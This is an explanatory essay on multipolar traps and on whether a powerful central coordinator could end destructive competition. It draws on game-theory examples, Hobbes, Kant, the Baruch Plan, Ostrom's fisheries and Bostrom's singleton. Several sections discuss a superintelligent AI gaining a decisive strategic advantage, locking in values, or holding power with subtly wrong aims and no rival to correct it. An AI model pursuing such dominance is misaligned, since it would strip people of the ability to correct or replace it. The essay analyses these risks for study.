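# Could a Powerful Central Coordinator End Destructive Competition, and What Would Be the Risks?

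## What a multipolar trap is and what a central coordinator would change

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party gains by sacrificing something they all value, so that all end up worse off. The parties may be fishers, companies, states or animals, and none has to be malicious or stupid. Each would prefer that everyone hold back, but any that holds back alone loses out to the others. One old answer is to give a central coordinator the power to set and enforce rules for all of them. The coordinator might be a fisheries agency, a king, a world government or, in proposals of the last few decades, a very capable artificial intelligence. Philosophers and economists have long debated whether such a coordinator would end the destructive competition or become a worse danger, and AI researchers now debate it too.

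In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander traced a long list of such situations to one principle. Competitors all want more of one thing, such as food, profit or military strength, and then get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they care about. Those who do so pull ahead, and those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once every survivor has made the same sacrifice, nobody is ahead any longer, and they have all lost what they gave up.

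He illustrates the trap with rats on an island. A few rats land there, find more food than they can eat and spend their spare time making art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them, as many as the island can feed, and from then on some of every generation starve. One sect gives up art and spends the time foraging. Its members die a little less often, so they make up more of each generation, until no rat makes art. A sect that tried to revive art would die out, as would one that limited itself to two young per couple. No rat ever decided that art was worthless. Giving it up did not leave the survivors better fed, because the population is still as large as the island can feed.

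States do something similar knowingly. A country that spends much less on its army than its neighbours risks invasion, so they all spend. But if they all spend the same amount, none is much safer than if all had spent half as much. In April 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated world military spending for 2025 at $2,887 billion. That was 2.5 per cent of world output and the highest figure in the institute's records, after eleven straight years of growth. US spending fell that year, while the rest of the world's rose by 9.2 per cent. Some of this spending is useful because it deters invasion, so the trap is only the part that does nothing but offset what rivals spend.

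People who build AI describe their own industry similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said by September that development needed to slow, but competition at home and with China, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition stood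 in the way.

### Two herders and a meadow

The political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, gave a numerical version of the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of a pasture open to all. In Hardin's account, a herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. In Ostrom's version, two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals well for one season. Each can graze half that number, or as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit.

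If both herders limit their grazing, each makes 10 units of profit. If both overgraze, each makes nothing. If only one overgrazes, he makes 11 and the other loses 1.

If the neighbour holds back, a herder gets 11 by overgrazing and 10 by restraint. If the neighbour overgrazes, the herder gets 0 by overgrazing and −1 by restraint. Overgrazing is better whatever the neighbour does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both herders reason correctly and overgraze, so each gets 0, though each would have got 10 if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

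Switching from restraint to overgrazing always gains a herder 1 unit and lowers his neighbour's payoff by 11 (from 10 to −1, or from 11 to 0). When both switch, each gains 1 and loses 11, so both end up with 0 instead of 10. Ostrom's herders overgraze even though they know the whole structure of the game, including the payoffs.

### What a fine changes

Now add an authority. In *Reflections on the Commons* Ostrom supposes that it knows how many animals the meadow can carry, catches every herder who overgrazes, and fines him 2 units. One herder's profit then looks like this:

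| His choice | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | −1 |
| Overgraze, no authority | 11 | 0 |
| Overgraze, certain fine of 2 | 9 | −2 |

With the fine in place, each herder does better by holding back whatever the other does, getting 10 rather than 9 if the other holds back and −1 rather than −2 if the other overgrazes. Both therefore hold back, and each makes 10. The authority has changed the payoff for overgrazing without making the herders kinder or wiser, or telling them anything new about the meadow. Any fine above 1 is enough, because a herder never gains more than 1 by overgrazing.

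In this simplified version, nobody ever pays the fine, because the threat of it is enough to make each herder show restraint. Each herder can also count on his neighbour, because he knows the neighbour faces the same threat. A bounty of 2 for restraint would change the choice equally well (12 against 11, and 1 against 0), but somebody would have to fund it every season.

Ostrom wrote out the calculation to show that advocates of central control were assuming accurate information about the meadow, perfect monitoring, reliable punishment and an authority that costs nothing to run.

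### Agreeing on a rule and enforcing it

The herders might instead meet before the season and agree on half the meadow each. Because the agreement doesn't change the profits, each can still make 1 more unit by breaking his word, and each knows the other can too. Standard theory therefore treats a promise as empty unless something in the game makes it binding.

The agreement is still useful, because without it nobody could say what counts as overgrazing or whom to fine. But a trap can persist if either the rule or the penalty is missing. Alexander described the active ingredients of government as "laws plus violence", or more abstractly, agreements and a way to enforce them. He found the same two ingredients in a classroom where students shun anyone who cheats, so the coordinator doesn't have to be a state or use fines.

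Enforcement depends in turn on what the enforcer can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, attributes the exception to the fact that other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from a distance but not an underground one. It argues that any speed limit on self-improving AI systems would face the same difficulty. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

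### Where real competitions differ from the herders

A real race may be easier to stop than the herder game, or it may not be a trap at all.

Even a herder who was certain that his neighbour would hold back would still overgraze for the extra gain. Other rivals would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-sided AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes. Both sides may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the fourth, which the model labels Trust, both sides would rather pause and are stopped only by the fear that the other will cheat. Rivals in that position need good evidence about each other, but they may not need anyone to punish them.

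A party may also expect to win. Suppose one herder is sure that open competition will ruin his neighbour and leave him with the whole meadow, worth 15. Mutual restraint, worth 10, is then a loss to him, and an authority that imposes it leaves him worse off. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that in the case of AI the race is still a trap, because a winner who got there by hurrying faces the same danger of catastrophe as everybody else. That can be true. If pursuing the prize of 15 carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 instead, it is worth 3.5 on average, and restraint at 10 is much better. But the conclusion depends on the size of the danger, and the parties don't agree about that. In September 2026 Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and someone who believes that has no reason to think he is in a trap.

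The herders choose once, whereas companies and states choose repeatedly and can watch each other in between. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that one AI company could stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed. If the herders could also choose again each season, a herder stuck at 0 would give up 1 unit by holding back for one season. If his neighbour then joined him for even one season, he would make 10 instead of 0, so holding back is worth trying if the chance of that is better than one in ten. Short pauses do happen. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. But this calculation fails if one season's lead is enough to win for good, and much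 of the argument about AI is over whether it would be.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, objects that his traps assume wholly selfish competitors, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would change the picture. The herder game allows a rough test. If a herder gives 95 per cent of the weight to his own profit and 5 per cent to his neighbour's, he counts his extra unit as a gain of 0.95 and his neighbour's lost eleven as a loss of 0.55, so he still overgrazes. At 90 and 10 per cent, the loss outweighs the gain and he holds back. The objection is therefore nearly right about the number, and it is right that a little concern for others makes a large difference. Such concern helps the rats much less, because the considerate sects on the island die out, so the competition removes the concern that might have ended it.

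### Singleton, superintelligence and lock-in

Most coordinators have limited power. A fisheries agency governs one fishery, and a national government has rivals abroad. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls a coordinator without such limits a singleton. He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government could be a singleton, whether democratic or dictatorial, and so could a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. All of these could solve coordination problems on a global scale.

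A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields of thought. It need not be a singleton, since several might exist at once, or many people might each control a copy.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), following Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other power large enough for complete world domination. A project with such a lead could use it to create a singleton. In the same piece, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group would ever get that far ahead. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

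Value lock-in occurs when one set of values or rules becomes so entrenched that later people cannot change it for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a more exact test, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this test, lock-in has happened once all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have held before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set.

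### Four questions about any coordinator

The fine works only if the authority has enough power to make herders pay it. A herder strong enough to ignore the authority, or a newcomer from the next valley whom it cannot reach, still has the same incentives as before the fine.

A central coordinator has to know how much grazing the meadow can bear and which herder has overgrazed. If it fines the wrong herder too often, both herders can end up worse off than they would be with no coordinator.

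An authority that can enforce its orders may still have unacceptable aims. A herder will obey any order that costs him less than the penalty for disobeying, so the fine of 2 that protects the meadow would also be enough to make each herder hand over 1 unit of profit a season to the authority's friends. Alexander hoped that a superintelligent "Gardener" would end the traps, provided it shared human values, but the power to punish would not give it those values.

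A central coordinator's aims may slip once it is in charge, or stay fixed long after everyone else has seen that they were mistaken. When a single state goes wrong today, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. Bostrom, who thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, warned that a bad one would lack these protections. With good enough surveillance and security technology, he added, it might last forever. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies the worry to a lone AI whose aims looked right at the start. If those aims were subtly wrong, or if the world changed beyond anything in the AI's training, there would be no rival or backup to catch the error. The paper also acknowledges that spreading power among many agents offers no guarantee either.

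## A ruler as the way out, from Hobbes to Ostrom, 1651 to 1990

The best-known argument for setting one power over everybody is in *Leviathan* (1651), which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote during the English civil wars. He asks what people would do without a government, and argues from there for a ruler with almost unlimited authority.

Hobbes thought that people differ less in strength than they suppose, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. So nobody can make himself safe by his own strength. Without a government there is also no law, and each person may take whatever he thinks will help him survive. Even someone content with what he has can't be sure his neighbour won't attack him, so it can make sense to attack first.

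Everyone can see that peace would be better, and they could promise one another to keep it, but whoever keeps that promise before the others do puts himself at their mercy. Hobbes observes that bees and ants live together peacefully by nature, while people do so only by agreement. An agreement lasts only if some common power makes people afraid to break it.

Hobbes's remedy is a contract "of every man with every man". Each person gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that all the others do the same. The ruler then has their combined strength. Hobbes thought the ruler needed that much power because people whom the ruler could not protect would go back to relying on their own weapons. The sovereign serves the same purpose for a whole society as the certain fine did for the two herders.

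### The unrestrained sovereign

The subjects make this contract with each other, so the sovereign promises nothing. Hobbes accepted that the sovereign therefore cannot break the contract, and that no subject can accuse him of injustice, because each has authorised everything he does. The philosopher John Locke objected in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that this was like taking care to avoid polecats and foxes and then feeling safe with a lion. A person who had faced neighbours about as strong as himself would now face a ruler with everybody's strength.

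Hobbes answered that a king with poor and weak subjects is poor and weak too, so a sensible king wants them to prosper. This argument holds only while the king needs his subjects to work, pay taxes and fight. Hobbes also thought that even a bad government does less harm than a civil war, which many of his readers in 1651 would have found easy to believe.

His most interesting answer is that anyone who wants to limit the sovereign needs a greater power to do it, and that power would then be the real sovereign, with nobody to limit it. But this assumes that one body must have power over all the others. If a parliament controls the money, judges can free prisoners and generals need both, each can obstruct the others without ruling them. Hobbes expected such divided power to end in war. Sometimes it has, but many countries have lived under it for generations.

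### Kant and the universal monarchy

A sovereign ends the war among his own subjects but still faces other sovereigns. Hobbes noticed that cities and kingdoms enlarge their territory out of fear of invasion, just as families once did. He did not propose a ruler for the whole world.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant considered that step in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) and rejected it. He thought the existence of many independent states was already a condition of war, but he still preferred it to a universal monarchy, in which one power has outgrown its neighbours and absorbed them. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so the world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", crush whatever was good in people, and finally collapse into anarchy.

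Kant's alternative was a federation of free states that would expand as more of them joined. Trade would give them reasons to keep the peace, and their rivalry would keep any one of them from dominating. But nobody could force a member to keep its word, which was the problem Hobbes had identified. Kant knew this and thought reason called for a world republic, but he offered the federation as a substitute because states would refuse to give up their sovereignty. It is less clear how far his fear of anarchy still applies, since he was writing when a government's orders travelled by horse and sailing ship.

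### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a world authority for atomic energy alone. The design came mostly from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the group did not think inspection would be enough, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. States would keep peaceful research and power stations. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

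President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch asked for an authority with these powers:

- ownership or management of all atomic activities that could threaten world security
- the right to inspect and license all the others
- the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than any state and could recognise misuse
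- free access for its inspectors

The monopoly was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could run certain plants, any such plant in other hands would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what it was for, as they would if states were allowed to run such plants for peaceful purposes.

Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had deliberately left out penalties so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought this a fatal gap. He estimated that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment in the Security Council, and Baruch wanted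 them to give up that veto in atomic matters.

The United States would wait until the whole system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

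So each government wanted the other to take the early risks. One of the authority's first tasks under Baruch's plan was to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its ore and of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the survey having given up very little.

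The commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the daily work of inspection but not on punishment. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto the plan was supposed to remove.

By March 1947 Gromyko was objecting to much more than the loss of the veto. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) quoted him as telling the council that the authority would have a majority whose goodwill his country could not count on, and that unlimited inspection would give it control of the Soviet economy. Whatever his motives, he had a point about the majority, since most UN members were then closer to the United States.

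The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had given way on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto close to worthless, because the only real punishment for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the others could go to war without the council's permission. They think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. The worst was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants.

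Neither government was very serious about the scheme by then. The Truman administration had lost hope in it by mid-1946 and kept talking largely for propaganda. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to David Holloway's essay *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

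While the United States was the only nuclear power, some Americans, including several generals, favoured using force, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the country to threaten war. But the United States could not be confident of imposing a coordinator on its main rival. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, too little intelligence to choose its targets, and a public tired of war.

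The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) applies this history to superintelligent AI and concludes that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One case from a time of unusual distrust can't show that such a monopoly is impossible, but it does show that a coordinator's future subjects may refuse to create it because of the same mutual distrust that makes them need it.

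### Hardin's mutual coercion

Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the source of Ostrom's meadow example, was mainly about population growth. Hardin argued that appeals to conscience would fail because people who agreed to have fewer children would leave fewer descendants than those who refused. Art died out among Alexander's rats for the same reason.

Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His model was taxes, which nobody enjoys paying but people vote to make compulsory because voluntary taxes would reward the selfish. This coercion is milder than Hobbes's, since a majority that has agreed to a rule can repeal it. Hardin accepted that the rules might be unfair, and wrote that injustice is preferable to total ruin. He also raised the old question of who will watch the watchers, and said that societies had yet to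 invent reliable ways of keeping them honest.

The Baruch Plan won a majority of ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to bind, did not vote for it. No police force could make the Soviet Union comply, whereas Hardin's taxpayers already live in a state whose police can enforce what the majority decides.

### How accurate the ruler has to be

In *Reflections on the Commons*, Ostrom replied to Hardin that a ruler may not know who has overgrazed. In her model, the authority still fines overgrazers 2 units, but it makes mistakes. It has probability *y* of fining a herder who has overgrazed and probability *x* of fining one who has held back. A perfect authority would have *y* = 1 and *x* = 0.

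Suppose the neighbour holds back. A herder who does the same can expect 10 − 2*x*, and one who overgrazes can expect 11 − 2*y*. Restraint pays if

10 − 2*x* > 11 − 2*y*, which means *y* − *x* > 0.5.

If the neighbour overgrazes, the comparison is between −1 − 2*x* and −2*y*, and the condition is the same. The authority must therefore be more than 50 percentage points more likely to fine the guilty than the innocent. If it judges both equally well, so that *x* = 1 − *y*, the condition becomes 2*y* − 1 > 0.5, and the authority must be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

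An authority that is right 70 per cent of the time leaves the herders worse off than having no authority. A herder whose neighbour holds back can expect 9.4 from restraint and 9.6 from overgrazing, so he overgrazes, and so does his neighbour. They ruin the meadow as they would have with no authority, but each also pays an average of 1.4 in fines, ending at −1.4 instead of 0.

A stronger authority could simply raise the fine. Ostrom's example keeps it at 2, and the extension that follows is not hers. With a fine of *F*, restraint pays if

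*F*(*y* − *x*) > 1.

A large enough fine can therefore prevent overgrazing even when the authority is bad at telling who overgrazes. For example, an authority might fine 56 per cent of overgrazers and 45 per cent of those who hold back, which is not much better than tossing a coin. With a fine of 10, a herder whose neighbour holds back can expect a profit of 5.5 from restraint and 5.4 from overgrazing, so he holds back and the meadow survives. But each herder's expected profit has fallen from 10 to 5.5, entirely because of fines for overgrazing he didn't do.

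The next table shows the level an authority's fine must exceed if the authority judges both kinds of herder equally well, and what a herder who obeys can expect to earn when the fine is near that level.

| How often the authority is right | Fine it must exceed | Expected profit of a herder who holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 9.9 |
| 75% | 2 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 5 | 8 |
| 55% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 52% | 25 | −2 |

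In the bottom row both herders obey, yet both are worse off than when they were overgrazing the meadow. If the authority keeps the fines, it also profits from its own mistakes and has little reason to improve. If *y* equals *x*, no fine of any size works, because a herder gains nothing by obeying. The calculation assumes that herders care only about their average profit; those who dislike risk would find a large, erratic fine even worse. Baruch's monopoly on dangerous plants can be read as an attempt to widen the gap between *y* and *x*, since his punishments might have included atomic attack and mistakes would have been unacceptable.

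### The fishers of Alanya

Ostrom's alternative game still includes enforcement, but the herders write their own contract and pay somebody to enforce it. If the enforcer costs *e*, each herder makes 10 − *e*/2. Neither has to sign, so neither will accept a contract that he expects to leave him worse off. The herders also see each other at work, so they already know much of what an outside official would have to find out.

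Her main example was the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, which the ecologist Fikret Berkes had studied. About a hundred fishers worked there, most of them in boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best places, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent about ten years trying out rules, and arrived at a system that works like this:

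1. Each September they draw up a list of everyone entitled to fish, and a list of named fishing places far enough apart that one boat's nets don't block the fish from the next.
2. They draw lots for the places.
3. From September to January each boat moves one place to the east every day. From January to May it moves one place to the west.

The fish migrate along the coast and back during the same months, so the daily move gives every boat a fair chance at them. A boat that draws a poor place soon moves to a better one.

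The system needed hardly any policing. A fisher who took a good place out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was, who had the strongest reason to object, and the others would take that person's side because they wanted their own turns protected. The fishers settled the few disputes that arose mostly in the local coffeehouse. In terms of the meadow example, *y* was close to 1 and *x* close to 0, so a small penalty was enough. Ostrom found light penalties for first offences in many of the long-lasting arrangements she studied. She doubted that officials in the capital could have designed the Alanya rules without sending staff to fish there for a long time, which fits the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among the people on the spot.

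Alanya is only a partial answer to Hobbes. The state was still in the background, since national law gave cooperatives a say over local arrangements and the fishers left copies of their list with the mayor and the police. The rules shared out fishing places without capping the total catch, so they dealt with fighting more directly than with overfishing. Ostrom also reported that larger, more divided fleets elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, had not managed anything similar.

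But groups without a ruler can sometimes enforce rules on a much larger scale. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central government. Several hundred men may join a raid even though many don't know each other, and the community beats or fines deserters. This enforcement helps the Turkana raid their neighbours successfully, so order within the group feeds competition between groups, as it did among Hobbes's kingdoms.

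### Who does the punishing

Nearly everyone lives under a central authority, which is odd if people can police themselves. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) tested this puzzle in the laboratory in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*. Each player received 20 units and could put some into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each player therefore earned the most by keeping his money, though the group earned the least if everyone did so. Before playing, ten players chose among a group with no punishment, a group in which members could punish each other, and a group in which one randomly chosen player did all the punishing. That player earned the average profit of the people under him, so he gained when they cooperated. Each point of punishment cost the punishing side 1 unit and the target 3.

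The researchers then varied whether reports of what others had contributed were accurate always, 90 per cent of the time, or half the time. The central punisher did no better than punishment by peers when the reports were perfect, and became popular only once they contained errors. In theory, selfish players should have chosen the central punisher when the reports were always or nearly always accurate. Even when the reports contained errors, Nicklisch and colleagues found that a central punisher drew a majority only if he punished cooperative players less often than peers did. Players left rulers who punished the innocent, an option Ostrom's herders do not have.

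How the punisher is chosen also seems to matter. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, ran a similar game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers who already belonged to 50 producer cooperatives. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) describes the usual version, in which whatever a player gives is doubled and shared among everyone. In a group of ten, a farmer who gives 100 shillings gets back only 20, while the group as a whole gets 200.

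In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri gave some groups of farmers a monitor with the power to punish. Some of these groups elected their monitor, and others had one chosen by lottery. Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, as Hobbes and Hardin would have expected, and the increase was larger when they had elected the monitor.

Hobbes's theory doesn't obviously explain that difference, because a fine costs the same whoever imposes it. The farmers may have trusted an elected monitor to punish the right people, or they may have felt bound by their own choice. Either way, a coordinator can use less force if its subjects accept it. But the game was played for small sums, and the monitors were members of the farmers' own communities whom they had worked with before. Gromyko, by contrast, was being asked to accept a monitor that he expected his rivals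 to choose.

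## The argument that only a single dominant power could end the competition, 1998 to 2014

Hardin had argued that people who chose small families would die out. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He thought property rights would be hard to enforce against ships moving at a good fraction of the speed of light, so he assumed that each star would belong to whoever reached it first.

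In Hanson's model a colony grows at a star for a while and then launches small ships, which he calls seeds, towards other stars. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many of them on the way. At the edge of the settled region, where the stars ahead are still free, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources the colony has built up, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive.

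Suppose *G* is 5. Some colonists could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or build faster seeds that take more resources, and still more than replace themselves. They would reach the next stars first, and soon only their descendants would be left at the edge. This can repeat as long as *G* is above 1. It stops when the colonies at the edge are moving as fast as they can without dying out. Each colony then puts all its resources into the next launch, and on average one of its seeds survives. So many seeds perish that, by Hanson's estimate, a trillion ordinary ones are worth no more than a million that are twice as good at getting through.

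This can happen even if none of the colonists wants it. If some stop to enjoy a star, others take the stars ahead. But Hanson had to assume that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently, and that the process has gone on long enough for the fastest to pull ahead. He noted that other assumptions would also be reasonable. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. In his model, the colonists can leave large amounts of unused resources behind them, so the "burning" in his title describes the edge of colonization better than the regions behind it.

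Hanson did not present the race as inevitable. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that what our descendants do in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Bostrom's two bad futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked what the same kind of competition might do to minds. He imagined a time when people can upload themselves by running a working copy of their brain on a computer. Uploads can copy themselves and rent skills. An upload that needs to do its accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, and it can use another company's module to manage its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing such things themselves are less efficient and lose out over time.

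This process may end with nothing left that resembles a person. Bostrom pictured a very rich society full of structures cleverer and more intricate than anything alive today. None of them would be conscious, so nobody would enjoy the wealth. He thought the disaster would be this lack of experience, and he had no objection to minds made of silicon.

In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humans enjoy jokes, sex, games, friendship and art because people with those tastes once left more descendants, but the tastes may not remain an advantage. The most successful beings of the future might do dull, intense work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic figure.

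Most people have become much richer over the last two centuries, which seems to point the other way. Bostrom attributed this to an unusual situation in which the economy can grow faster than the population, because most people don't want as many children as they could have and children take many years to grow up. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would be an adult. If uploads were free to multiply, their numbers might double in days, and no economy could keep up. Average income would fall until it barely paid for the next copy, much as the food supply limits the rats on Alexander's island.

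Bostrom wanted to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to improve things, and did not predict either future. He pointed out that the long rise from microbes to people is weak evidence for this belief, because nobody is there to notice on planets where evolution went badly.

### Why a local power would not be enough

If such a future were the default, Bostrom saw only two ways to avoid it: preventing the ruthless competitors from ever existing, or changing the conditions under which they win.

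He thought preventing them altogether was hopeless. Uploads could check every copy for errors, but new kinds of character would still emerge as people grew up, learned, enhanced themselves and combined modules in new ways. Stopping that would take a society in which nobody could experiment. It would also come too late, since some people alive today would willingly copy themselves a million times and give up leisure if that got them ahead.

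Bostrom therefore preferred to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise people who keep whole minds and enjoyable lives, whom he sometimes calls hobbyists. Outsourcing would then continue only where it was most useful. The tax would serve the same purpose as the fine on Ostrom's herders.

Bostrom doubted that a free market would protect the hobbyists, even though people already spend their own money on concerts and holidays. The maximizers, who devote everything to growth, might rob the hobbyists or get governments to pass laws that favour maximizers. Values might also drift, so that some hobbyists' descendants become maximizers and too few people change the other way. The survival of enjoyable lives is also a public good. A million people may all want music to exist in the distant future, but each spends the money on something else, knowing that his own contribution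 would make almost no difference.

He argues for a singleton on the grounds that a country that taxes its maximizers while its rivals do not will lower its output and grow more slowly than they do. The competition it has suppressed at home would then "simply reemerge at a higher level". This might happen soon, because a government that foresaw the danger would probably cut its support for hobbyists well before any rival overtook it.

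A numerical example shows how this works. The figures are invented, since Bostrom gives none. Maximizers start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and grow at 3 per cent a year, while everyone else grows at 2 per cent. The maximizers begin with 1 unit for every 99 that the others hold, and that ratio rises by about 1 per cent a year, so they hold half of everything when

e^(0.01*t*) = 99, which gives *t* ≈ 460 years.

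A worldwide annual tax of 1 per cent on the maximizers' wealth removes the difference, and their share stays at 1 per cent. Now suppose the world consists of two equal powers and only one has the tax.

| Year | Maximizers' share, no tax anywhere | Maximizers' share, worldwide tax | Taxing power's share of the world, if the other does not tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 230 | 9% | 1% | 48% |
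| 460 | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| 690 | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| 920 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

For two centuries the taxing power hardly notices any loss. After nine centuries, its share of the world has fallen from half to a hundredth, although its policy worked perfectly within its own borders. With uploads, this could happen much faster. If the maximizers doubled relative to everyone else each week, they would grow from 1 per cent to half in less than seven weeks.

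In this example, the taxing power's wealth has still grown by 2 per cent a year throughout. Bostrom distinguished between dying out and shrinking as a share of the whole. He doubted that hobbyists could keep their property for ever next to much stronger neighbours. Even if they could, he thought the result would be a disaster, because the maximizers would use up the space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Somebody who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere, and not about how many there are, has less reason to agree with him. The question for that person is whether a small, rich country can defend itself, as some do.

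### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's term "singleton" could describe an alliance as well as a single world ruler. He considered the possibility that the maximizers and hobbyists would fight a war in shifting alliances. If technology let people scan each other's minds and commit themselves permanently to one side, the hobbyists on the winning side would be safe for good. But Bostrom argued that such an alliance would itself be a singleton, and that it would be better to create one without the war.

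In *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom also counts as a singleton a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. A superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible to the people living under it, keeping the peace and enforcing a few background rules, and it would not need to have the usual faults of a large bureaucracy. His conclusion is therefore nearly true by definition, because almost anything that reliably solved coordination problems for the whole world would count as a singleton. In effect, he argued that the solution has to cover everyone, which leaves open whether it needs one body at the top.

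His list of benefits includes ending arms races and Hanson's race for the stars. A singleton that people set up in advance might also stop one state or group from using a technological lead to take everything for itself. (That group might otherwise become a singleton too, on much worse terms.)

The main drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilization. People in a badly governed state today may be able to emigrate, copy a better-run neighbour, or benefit from foreign inventions or another state's intervention. A good singleton could replace some of these options by deliberately keeping many different societies within it, but it would decide how different they could be. Bostrom added that trying to create a singleton by force could be very dangerous when the other side also has weapons, and that trying to prevent one could also be dangerous in some situations.

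### The 2008 dispute over one dominant AI
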